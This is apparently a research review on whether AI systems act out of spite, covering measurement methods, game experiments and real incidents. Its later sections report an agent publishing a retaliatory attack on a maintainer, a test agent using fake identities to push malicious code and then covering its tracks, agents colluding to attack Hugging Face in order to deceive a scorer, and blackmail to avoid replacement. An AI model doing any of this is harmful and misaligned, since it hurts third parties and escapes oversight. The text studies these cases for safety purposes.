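Once testers have excluded other motives, an agent that gives up 1 to make another lose 4, with no later benefit, has a λ (the weight it puts on the other's loss) of at least 0.25. If it then refuses to give up 1 to make the other lose 2, its λ is at most 0.5. Offers with ratios between these two would narrow the range. Testers need to repeat the offers with different targets, because a vengeful agent has a higher λ towards those who cheated it.

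A hidden benefit makes the estimate of λ too high. Let c be the agent's cost, d the other's loss and b the benefit the agent expects later. The agent will do the harm whenever λd + b exceeds c. If the purchasing system gives up 1 to make its rival lose 4, and expects the deletion to bring in future business worth 0.6, its choice shows only that λ is at least (1 − 0.6)/4, or 0.1.

Language models are also inconsistent, so a single choice proves little. A common way to allow for this is to assume that the chance of choosing harm is

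1 / (1 + e^(−β(λd − c))),

where β measures how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. Suppose an agent accepts the offer to pay 1 to cost another 4 in 69% of trials, and the offer to pay 1 to cost another 2 in 31%. These rates correspond to

β(4λ − 1) = 0.8 and β(2λ − 1) = −0.8,

which give λ = 1/3 and β = 2.4.

Some harmful choices may be accidents. An indifferent agent that picks at random between two options in a tenth of trials will choose the harmful one 5% of the time. That rate will stay the same as the damage grows, whereas a spiteful agent's rate will rise.

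*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies a richer version of this method to three language models. It estimates the models' preferences together with random errors, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the previous action. The models played three games about shared resources and risks against a scripted partner. The researchers told the models the partner's rule in advance, so a wrong guess about the partner is less likely to look like a preference.

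Their formula can't directly register spite, though. It values the players' money at

(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff,

where a, the altruism weight, lies between 0 and 1. When nothing else matters to the agent, this is equivalent to a λ of −a/(1 − a), which is never positive. A spiteful agent would get an altruism weight of about zero, the same as a selfish one. A separate term can register a liking for unequal payoffs, but it treats a gap in the partner's favour just like a gap in the agent's own. It therefore can't describe an agent that wants its rival to lose whoever is ahead. A study of spite would need to let a fall below zero.

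### What would make a result believable?

A measured λ is useful only if it helps predict what a system will do in other settings. Under Taylor's agenda, researchers would check whether different methods for measuring the same property agree and, when the methods disagree, find out which one better predicts behaviour in new settings.

Abels and colleagues found that tests and games can give very different estimates of a model's altruism. They gave the same three models 15 tests, ten established and five new, in which the model chooses between options such as ways of dividing money. With no persona instruction, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in these tests, which corresponds to a λ of about −1. In the games, the altruism weight was close to zero, so someone who had used only the tests would have thought the models much kinder than their play suggested.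 Estimates from the tests also underpredicted how much money the models would secure for themselves in the last round of the games, while estimates from one game retained some predictive value in the others.

Taylor also wants researchers to check whether small changes, such as rewording, alter the result. If the purchasing system's λ falls from 0.4 to zero when "betrayed" becomes "did not deliver", the test has probably measured how the system responds to stories about betrayal. Taylor also proposes deliberately searching for outputs that a measurement would misclassify. For example, a spite test might flag an agent that deleted a rival's file after mistaking it for a virus.

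Testers also need to know that their method can detect spite when it is present. Taylor describes experiments by Maxime Riché that train models to behave spitefully in simple scenarios and then examine whether the behaviour carries over to other settings. Testers could also try their method on such models, since a test that misses spite in a model trained for it can't show that an ordinary model lacks it. However, if developers use a test's results as a training signal, the test becomes a much less useful measure, because the model may learn to pass it without losing the motive.

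None of these checks tests the situation that matters most, a conflict between powerful AI systems. Taylor says researchers can't currently simulate such a conflict faithfully enough to confirm that a measurement predicts what happens in it, and may never be able to. The agenda instead recommends measurements that predict behaviour across the range of settings researchers can check.

Very weak spite would be hard to tell from indifference, though it could still matter in a very powerful AI. In an ordinary test with the earlier β of 2.4, where the agent can give up 1 to make another lose 10, an agent with a λ of 0.001 would accept 8.5% of the time and an indifferent agent 8.3%. Telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of trials. Testers could offer far more damage for the same sacrifice, but the agent might not believe the offer.

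### What models say and what they choose

Even people's answers about their own motives can mislead, so a model's answers may be unreliable too, although asking it what it wants would be much easier than other tests. When Crockett and colleagues asked punishers about their motives, their ratings of retribution had almost no correlation with how much they had spent on it (0.02), while the correlation for deterrence was 0.42.

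Language models can state consistent preferences that have little influence on their work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from different countries or adopting different policies. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices on average.

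The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The instructions stated that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

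If the models had cared about the outcomes, they should have written better entries for the ones they preferred. But entries written for preferred outcomes won only 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against entries without one, which shows that the models were able to do better work.

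A model that repeatedly says it would prefer a rival to fail may therefore do nothing to cause it. Researchers could adapt the experiment by promising that a winning entry will ruin a rival's project. Even if the model wrote no better, it might still press a button that ruined the project directly, since choosing an action differs from putting more effort into a task. Consequences did sometimes affect the writing. When winning would fund something generally harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated consequence. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models.

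Other researchers make the model act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. One would not expect either tendency from an assistant that wants to be as helpful and honest as possible.

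None of the tasks tested for a wish to hurt anyone, but the results show how a spite test could go wrong. Deleting a rival's file is less work than writing a complaint, so a model that avoids tedious work might delete the file just to save effort. Some models also strongly favoured the option in a particular position, either first or second. In the more extreme cases, this bias was enough for the option in that position to win at least 76% of the time against an equally attractive one. Such a model would look hostile if the harmful option were always in its favoured position.

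Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues think this is a smaller problem for their experiment because few of the choices had an obvious right answer. In a test for spite, the right answer is usually obvious, so a model might choose it just because it suspects that someone is watching.

### Looking inside the model

Probes of a model's internal activity might help with models that behave well only in tests. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between two tasks at a time, and trained a probe on each model to predict how strongly the model favoured a task. On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the models' preferences at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

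The researchers also raised Gemma's activity along the probe's direction for one task and lowered it for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task's activity they raised. The probe seems to detect something that can control the model's choices. Researchers could use a similar probe to check whether a model values a rival's loss even when the loss doesn't benefit the model. They could then suppress that valuation and see whether the harmful behaviour stops.

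But the readings depend on the character the model is playing. When Gemma played an ordinary assistant, the reading was 4.52 points higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. When it was told to be evil, the reading was 1.15 points higher for harmful tasks. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of underlying preferences that stay the same across characters. So a higher reading for harmless tasks in the ordinary assistant can't rule out spite in a character that another prompt would bring out. A hostile reading from a character also doesn't show that the hostility will last.

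A probe reading alone also can't show whether a model wants a rival's loss for its own sake or for what the model would gain from it. Researchers would still have to vary how useful the loss is to the model, as in the behavioural experiment. Wu and Shi's probes don't help here because they concern the motives a model sees in other people. To train a probe for a model's own spite, researchers would first have to use behavioural tests to find examples of spiteful behaviour.

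## What do models do when an experiment lets them punish, retaliate or escalate?

Language models punish rule-breakers readily, often more readily than people do. Researchers have seldom tested whether models would also pay to hurt somebody who has done nothing wrong, so almost nothing is known about this. Most of the experiments use games from economics in which a player can pay to reduce another's earnings, or can stop cooperating after a betrayal. Each game rules out only some of the explanations other than spite, such as deterrence and role play.

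### Punishing on a stranger's behalf

The largest experiment tested third-party punishment, in which an observer can pay to punish someone who has treated a stranger unfairly. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 4,068 agents built on four language models with 1,159 people. Together they made 796,100 decisions.

In each round, Player 1 divided 30 points with Player 2, who had to accept. The split was either equal or favoured Player 1, from 16:14 up to 20:10. The observer had 10 points and could keep them all, or give up a stated amount, from 0 to 9 points, to cut Player 1's earnings to zero. Player 2's earnings stayed the same either way. Every participant saw every split paired with every amount, 60 combinations in all, and was told in the instructions that each round involved new players.

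People punished more when the split was more unequal, and less when punishing cost more. Overall, the models punished more often than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were 11.7 times the odds for people, and for DeepSeek-R1 the ratio was 44.9. In a situation where people punished half the time, these ratios would mean that o3-mini punished 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 98%.

The models also reacted to a 16:14 split almost as strongly as to a 20:10 split. They mostly accepted equal splits, but almost always punished Player 1 for taking even one point more than half. The cost of punishing influenced them less than it influenced people. When Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the decisions, cost contributed 31% of the prediction for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more often when punishing cost more.

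This is punitive behaviour in Taylor's sense, since Player 1 lost 16 points for taking one too many. The severity is partly due to the game, which offered no smaller fine. But an observer who thought the fine excessive could have declined to impose it, and people declined much more often than the models did.

The design rules out several motives for punishment. The observer would never meet Player 1 again, so punishment could not improve Player 1's later behaviour towards the observer or weaken a competitor. A plain dislike of inequality doesn't explain punishing a 16:14 split either, because punishment makes the points less equal. It changes the three players' points from 16, 14 and 10 to 0, 14 and at most 10.

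General spite also explains the results poorly. Punishment was free in a tenth of the rounds, so an agent with any positive λ towards everyone would have destroyed Player 1's 15 points in those rounds, even after an equal split. The models generally accepted equal splits, which suggests that they seldom did this, although an average over all ten costs could obscure some punishment of equal splits when it was free.

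The remaining explanation is a tendency to penalise people who break a norm, which could be either norm enforcement or vengefulness. The game's results can't distinguish the two because the only way to respond to unfairness was to hurt the person responsible. Researchers could add an option to compensate Player 2 at the same price. An agent that still preferred to hurt Player 1 would look more vengeful.

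Before each decision, Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, which probably raised the rates of punishment. When they left the question out in a second experiment, participants punished less. The question's effect on o3-mini was about the same as on people, and larger in the other three models. Liu and colleagues conclude that an emotion-like state guides the models' decisions. A simpler possibility is that once a model has written a very negative rating, a harsh decision becomes the more natural continuation of the text.

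Newer models have since replaced all four. The two trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two, so later models may be less extreme. Role play may also explain the results, because each agent received the profile of a human participant, including age, gender and scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice. Agents without a profile behaved less like people. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants but nothing to the models, which may be one reason cost affected the models less.

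Other experiments make the model the victim. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model gives its partner 50 points, learns that the partner gave nothing back, and can then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. An agent with no other motive would pay if its λ towards the partner were above 0.2. To separate vengefulness from general spite, researchers would need to make the same offer after the partner had been generous. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models can pay to reward others as well as to punish them. Including both options is useful because an agent that cares only about upholding a norm might do so through rewards.

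### Holding a grudge

Researchers use repeated games to test whether a model retaliates and for how long. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, the earlier example for grim trigger, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or cheat.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It did the same when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the currency.

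This looks vindictive, but cheating was also the most profitable move. Against a partner that always cooperates, a player with the earlier payoffs earns 5 points a round by cheating and 3 by cooperating. The partner gets 0 if the player cheats and 3 if it cooperates. Once the partner's payoff is included, cheating is still worth 5 and cooperation is worth 3 − 3λ, so an agent will cheat whenever λ is above −2/3. Even an agent that valued its partner's points at half its own (λ = −1/2) would cheat. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would cheat once and then cooperate, GPT-4 cheated in every round, so it did not need to be wronged first.

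When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it instead started cooperating again in round 3. Cheating would still have earned more against a partner that went on cooperating, so greed alone doesn't explain this. A vengeful agent might forgive an accident, but a model could also have learned from human text that reasonable players overlook mistakes. The researchers set GPT-4 to give its most likely answer every time, so each version of the game is close to a single observation.

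*Nicer Than Humans* reports that other early models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) were gentler, cooperating more than people usually do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. For the cooperation games, Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated right after its opponent had cooperated, and how often it did so right after its opponent had cheated.

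| Model | After cooperation | After cheating | Affonso's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocal |

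"Grudge-holder" is a stronger description than these figures justify. GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet only Gemini gets the label. The measure also covers only the round after the offence. An agent that always copies its opponent's last move would never cooperate in that round, but it would forgive as soon as the opponent cooperated again. Testing for a grudge would require measuring how a model treats an opponent that cheated several rounds ago and has cooperated since.

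Llama 3.3 treated cooperators worse than cheats. Affonso knows of no strategy that matches this pattern. It resembles spite, but a selfish player that makes random errors could also produce it. Cheating gains 2 points over cooperating when the other side cooperates, but only 1 when the other side cheats, so a selfish player would be less likely to cooperate by mistake when it expected cooperation. This explanation is only a conjecture, because Affonso combined games with different payoffs.

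Models also differ in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini's defection in the last round hurt partners who had not wronged it, but it also earned points, so it is better evidence of self-interest than of spite. Affonso ran each combination of game and opponent only once for the most capable models, so their figures are rough.

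*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) instead varied the chance that each round would be the last. When that chance was 10%, Gemini returned to cooperation only 3.4% of the time after a partner had exploited it, and at 25% it did so only 1.7% of the time. At 75% it cheated whatever its partner had done. A purely vengeful agent would still have treated partners who had cheated differently from those who hadn't, so self-interest again explains the result better. OpenAI's model became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%, which neither self-interest nor vengefulness would predict.

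The prisoner's dilemma is a poor way to measure λ, because defecting in any round hurts the other player and also raises the model's own score in that round. The only loss comes later, if a partner who would have cooperated stops doing so. These games can show that a model reciprocates or exploits, but a spiteful model and a selfish one will often make the same moves.

### Simulated nuclear crises

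In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

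No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. In rare cases, they launched full-scale nuclear attacks on the opponent.

The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Against the other models, Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won three-quarters of its games with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but would use strategic nuclear weapons if it was otherwise going to lose at the deadline.

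This suggests that the models escalated in order to win. A deadline changes what an attack can achieve but not how much it harms the other country, so an agent that mainly wanted to cause harm should have been less sensitive to the deadline. Every game also had a winner and a loser, and in such a contest, as in the zero-sum games used for training, a spiteful player has reason to choose many of the same moves as one that is indifferent to its opponent.

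Role play is an obvious alternative explanation. Payne told the models to act as national leaders in a setting loosely based on the Cold War, and gave one leader a taste for risk. Payne also reviews earlier studies, which found that models are very sensitive to how a military scenario is framed. In one of them, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

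A small change would make the simulation more informative about vengefulness. After a country has been destroyed, researchers could unexpectedly offer the losing model one last retaliatory strike and tell it that the simulation would end immediately afterwards. The strike could not save the country or deter a future opponent, and if the model had never threatened one, it would have no threat to honour. The model might still launch because it was imitating a wartime leader, so the researchers should repeat the offer in a plainer setting without assigned characters.

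In Payne's simulation, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that model learned that this was an accident. Comparing how opponents reacted to accidents with and without a believable explanation would test whether Akata and colleagues' finding about mistakes holds when the damage is much worse.

### Turning up a model's anger

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) changed a model's internal activity as well as observing its choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling a particular emotion, covering 171 emotions in all. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the relevant stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They call the resulting direction in the model's activity an emotion vector.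 Adding some of that vector to the activity while the model runs is called steering.

They then used steering in a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research.

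Moderate steering towards anger made blackmail more common. Under strong steering, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

Blackmail is instrumental here because it might stop the model from being replaced. Revealing the affair hurts the executive and gives up the model's best means of protecting itself, so it resembles the purchasing system's complaints about Anna more closely than anything in the games does. If the model had revealed the affair without steering, and in order to hurt the executive, that would have been a clear case of vengefulness.

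But the researchers induced the anger by steering the model. The result suggests that a model can act vengefully when a particular internal pattern is strong enough, though it doesn't show how often that would happen without steering. Strong steering might also have impaired the model's planning, so that it revealed the affair without working out that it would lose its leverage. Or the model may have decided that colleagues deserved to know.

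Researchers could check for general disorganisation by letting the angry model delete its own useful work as well. They could also run the test after the replacement, when blackmail would be pointless and exposing the executive could only hurt him.

In ordinary conditions, Claude tends to choose against activities associated with hostility. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time, from a set of 64, and scored each activity based on the choices. The more an activity activated the "hostile" vector, the lower its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.74). Adding that vector while the model read about an activity lowered the activity's score by 303 points on average. On this scale, an activity scored 303 points below another should be chosen over it about 15% of the time. These are stated preferences, though, which may have little effect on a model's work.

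The vectors also provide little evidence about lasting resentment, because they mostly represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that would amount to a mood. A model can still look back at an earlier insult that remains in the text available to it. An agent that keeps written notes about past disputes could therefore act on a grudge without staying angry in between.

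Anger can also arise on someone else's behalf. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, poorer people who were spending heavily. That response resembles the negative ratings models gave after unfair splits in Liu and colleagues' game. Such anger could support either a refusal to help or a wish to punish, so anger alone doesn't show whether a model is conscientious or vengeful.

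### Harming someone who has done nothing

The most direct test of general spite would let a model give up some of its own resources to hurt an innocent stranger and get nothing in return. No one seems to have published such a test on a leading model from 2026, which is the largest gap in the evidence.

Economists already have a suitable design, the money-burning game. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used a version in which each player had 40 tokens and could spend up to 20 of them to destroy another participant's bonus of 100. The instructions stated that nobody would profit from the destruction. An agent with λ above 0.2 and no other motive would destroy the whole bonus.

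But both the players who made this choice and their targets were people, and the targets had relied on a language model for their work. The researchers wanted to know whether players would punish people whose money they considered undeserved. To test an AI for general spite, they would have to put a model in the player's place and give it a target that had earned the bonus honestly.

Another established test is the social value orientation slider. A participant makes six choices about how to divide points with a stranger, with nine options each time. The average amounts then give an angle:

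angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)).

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives the usual categories for a participant's angle. An angle below −12.04° counts as competitive, and one between −12.04° and 22.45° counts as individualistic. The stranger has done nothing to provoke the participant, so a negative angle can indicate spite.

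However, the category can miss mild spite. In one of the original items, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf designed in 2011, the participant can take 100 points and leave the stranger 50, or take 85 and leave 15. The second option lowers the participant's payoff by 15 points and the stranger's by 35, so only an agent with λ above 15/35, or about 0.43, would choose it. An agent with λ = 0.1 would take the 100 and score about −7.8°, which counts as individualistic.

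A different item would reveal that agent: the participant gets 85 points whatever happens and chooses only how much the stranger gets, from 15 to 85. An agent with any positive λ would choose 15. Researchers who give the slider to models should therefore report this item separately and vary the order of its options.

Studies of language models have mostly used the slider with models that were given an orientation. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) assigned models target values, one of them competitive, and measured how closely their choices matched those values. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gave the leaders of simulated groups personas that ranged from altruistic to competitive. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation* also gives models an orientation. If a model tries to beat a stranger because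 its instructions call for a competitive character, that shows only that it can play such a character.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, comes closest to testing unprovoked harm. It adapts the experiment in which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that people in some cities punish generous contributors. The agents played ten rounds in groups of four. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Punishment was anonymous and again cost 1 token for every 3 removed.

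Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and calculated how much the punishment a member received changed with each extra token that member contributed. A positive slope in the table means that members who contributed more received more punishment. The last column shows the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

| Parameters in the model | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Correlation with punishment received |
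|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the models punished generous members more over the whole game, and the usual explanations other than spite don't fit well. Punishing generous members increases inequality, because they already keep fewer tokens than the rest of their group. Deterring generosity would also hurt the punisher, since everyone profits from the pot. The near-zero correlations suggest that the agents were not taking revenge for earlier punishment.

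Confusion is a more plausible explanation than spite. The 7-billion-parameter model's pattern of punishment in the first round was the opposite of its pattern over the whole game, and the largest model punished low contributors instead. The smaller models also contributed more when the instructions described a competition than when they described teamwork, which suggests that they did not understand the instructions well. A model might have written larger numbers next to the members who had contributed larger numbers.

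Teo tried calling the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" and found that the wording had no consistent effect on contributions, but considerably changed how punishment varied with a member's contribution. A model that misread "points" as a reward would give more of them to generous members. Teo also recorded zero punishment whenever the software couldn't read an answer, and recommends replication before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

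A fair test would first check that a capable model understands the payoffs of a money-burning game, then have it play without an assigned persona. Researchers could run the same test on models with emergent misalignment to find out whether they would pay to harm another player.

### Which results look like spite?

Evidence of general spite should show an agent harming a target that did not provoke it, even though the harm also leaves the agent worse off. The main results differ on both points.

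| Behaviour | Did the harm cost the agent anything? | Had the target provoked it? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing unfair splits (Liu and colleagues) | Usually, up to 9 of its 10 points | Yes, by treating someone else unfairly | Strict norm enforcement, possibly vengefulness |
| Refusing to cooperate again (Akata and colleagues) | No, it earned more | Yes | Self-interest |
| Escalating a nuclear crisis (Payne) | It carried risks but could bring victory | The target was a rival | Strategy and role play |
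| Exposing the affair under strong anger (Anthropic) | Yes, its leverage | Yes, by planning to replace it | Induced vengefulness or poor planning |
| Punishing generous contributors (Teo) | Yes, 1 token for every 3 removed | No | Confusion, possibly spite |

Only Teo's result meets both conditions, and it comes from small models that may have misunderstood the game. The case of the exposed affair is better evidence that a capable model can produce something like vengefulness, but the model did so only after researchers had altered its activity.

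Strict norm enforcement has much stronger support, and it could be dangerous even without spite. An agent that treats a one-point advantage almost like a five-point one, and largely ignores what it loses by punishing, could do a lot of harm over minor offences. It would also keep finding offenders, since few people follow every rule exactly. If such an agent had real power, the people it punished might have little reason to care whether it acted out of spite or to uphold a rule.

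## Have AI systems outside the laboratory acted as if out of spite?

In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, which looks a lot like revenge. Such incidents involve real people, but they lack the controls of an experiment. Nobody has made sure that the harm is useless to the agent, or removed its instructions to see whether the hostility remains. An investigator has to infer the motive from what the system wrote and did, and from whatever its operator chooses to disclose.

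Chatbots had threatened people before that. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot. The Center on Long-Term Risk recalls that for a short time it was prone to threatening users, being jealous of a user's wife and starting fights about the date. Bing Chat could do little except write text, so it gave up nothing by making a threat and had almost no way to carry one out. Resentment would explain only part of this behaviour, since a user who gives the correct date hasn't wronged anyone, and jealousy of a user's wife suggests romantic attachment. A persona could account for all of it, and the center links the episode to personas.

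### The agent whose code was refused

Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts that volunteers help maintain. An AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun offered the project a small change that cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, turned it down because he had reserved the task for people. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written up the task to give new programmers an easy first contribution, and that writing it up took longer than making the change himself would have.

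The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. The agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and posted the link under its rejected code. It also wrote an account of the episode, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). The section called "Counterattack" describes the post as scathing and attributes the refusal to "ego and insecurity". The lessons the agent listed include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

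The attack fits vengefulness in that the agent targeted the person who had thwarted it. But its plans were largely about getting code accepted: it would watch how Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers and keep contributing. Shambaugh took the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. This had some chance of working, since about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The agent also planned to document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights", which sounds more like norm enforcement or deterrence.

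Rathbun published its post at once, which fits less well with a wish to get its code accepted. A blackmailer would have held the post back as leverage and threatened to publish it. Rathbun noted with apparent satisfaction that it had created a permanent public record, so Shambaugh couldn't have made the post disappear by accepting the code. Claude similarly gave up its leverage when Anthropic's researchers strongly steered it towards anger. However, shaming someone only works after publication, and Rathbun may never have considered a bargain.

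We can't estimate λ from the attack, because the agent gave up so little to carry it out. Writing the post used some computing time. The agent may also have lost the maintainers' goodwill, but nothing in Rathbun's account suggests that it expected this.

### What the operator had told it

Before anyone knew who ran the agent, Shambaugh considered whether a person had told it to retaliate or the attack had resulted from the file that defined its personality. He collected data on the agent's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack 8 hours in. Shambaugh regards this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity pattern makes it unlikely that a person was directing every step, but one short message at the right moment would have left the same pattern.

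The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator claims not to have started the attack or read it before publication, and Shambaugh believes this. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want". When the agent reported negative feedback, the operator supposedly told it only to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack.

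The personality file, SOUL.md, describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contains instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI bully it, and to "Push back when necessary", but none to take revenge. Shambaugh reports that the operator had also told the agent to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An agent following all these instructions might well write an indignant post about a refusal without caring whether Shambaugh suffered.

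The instructions don't fully explain what the agent did. Nothing in them suggested searching a person's history for material to use against them, and the file's "only real rule" began with "Don't be an asshole". The agent also had permission to rewrite the file, so it may have written some of the combative wording itself.

According to Matt in *Misaligned PRs*, a blog post about the case, the agent later apologised. This is weak evidence against a lasting grudge, since an agent can apologise as easily as it can insult someone, and the operator's request for more professional behaviour may have prompted the apology.

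### Fake identities in a British test

In July 2026, another agent tried to get code past a volunteer maintainer and reacted very differently to resistance. It was being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI ran simulated hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

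AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

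AISI attributes all this to the agent trying to complete its task. The agent's reaction to the challenge supports that explanation, because an agent that wants approval has good reason to cover its tracks and try again. A vengeful agent would have had reason to retaliate against whoever exposed it, but AISI describes no retaliation. Yet Mythos 5 could have done more damage than Rathbun, since malicious code in a public project can reach everyone who installs the project.

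In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. That would explain why it looked elsewhere in those runs, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI hasn't established when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its conduct is poor evidence of how it would treat someone it believed to be real.

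### The attack on Hugging Face

Hundreds of agents took part in an attack that same month, apparently without ill will towards the victim. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

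The fullest account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But the agents wrongly believed that the program scoring the test would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag by an unintended route.

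The agents therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, which required knowing how it worked. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes METR's explanation that they searched for exposed Hugging Face credentials because records of other runs might contain clues. METR concludes that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers.

On this account, the agents placed no value on Hugging Face's losses. If they had already known how the scorer worked, they would have had little reason to attack. They recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, so ignorance doesn't excuse it. The online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* reports that one agent refused to take part and described another agent's activity as malicious. Those that joined acted as one would expect if they cared about their scores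 and were indifferent to the company.

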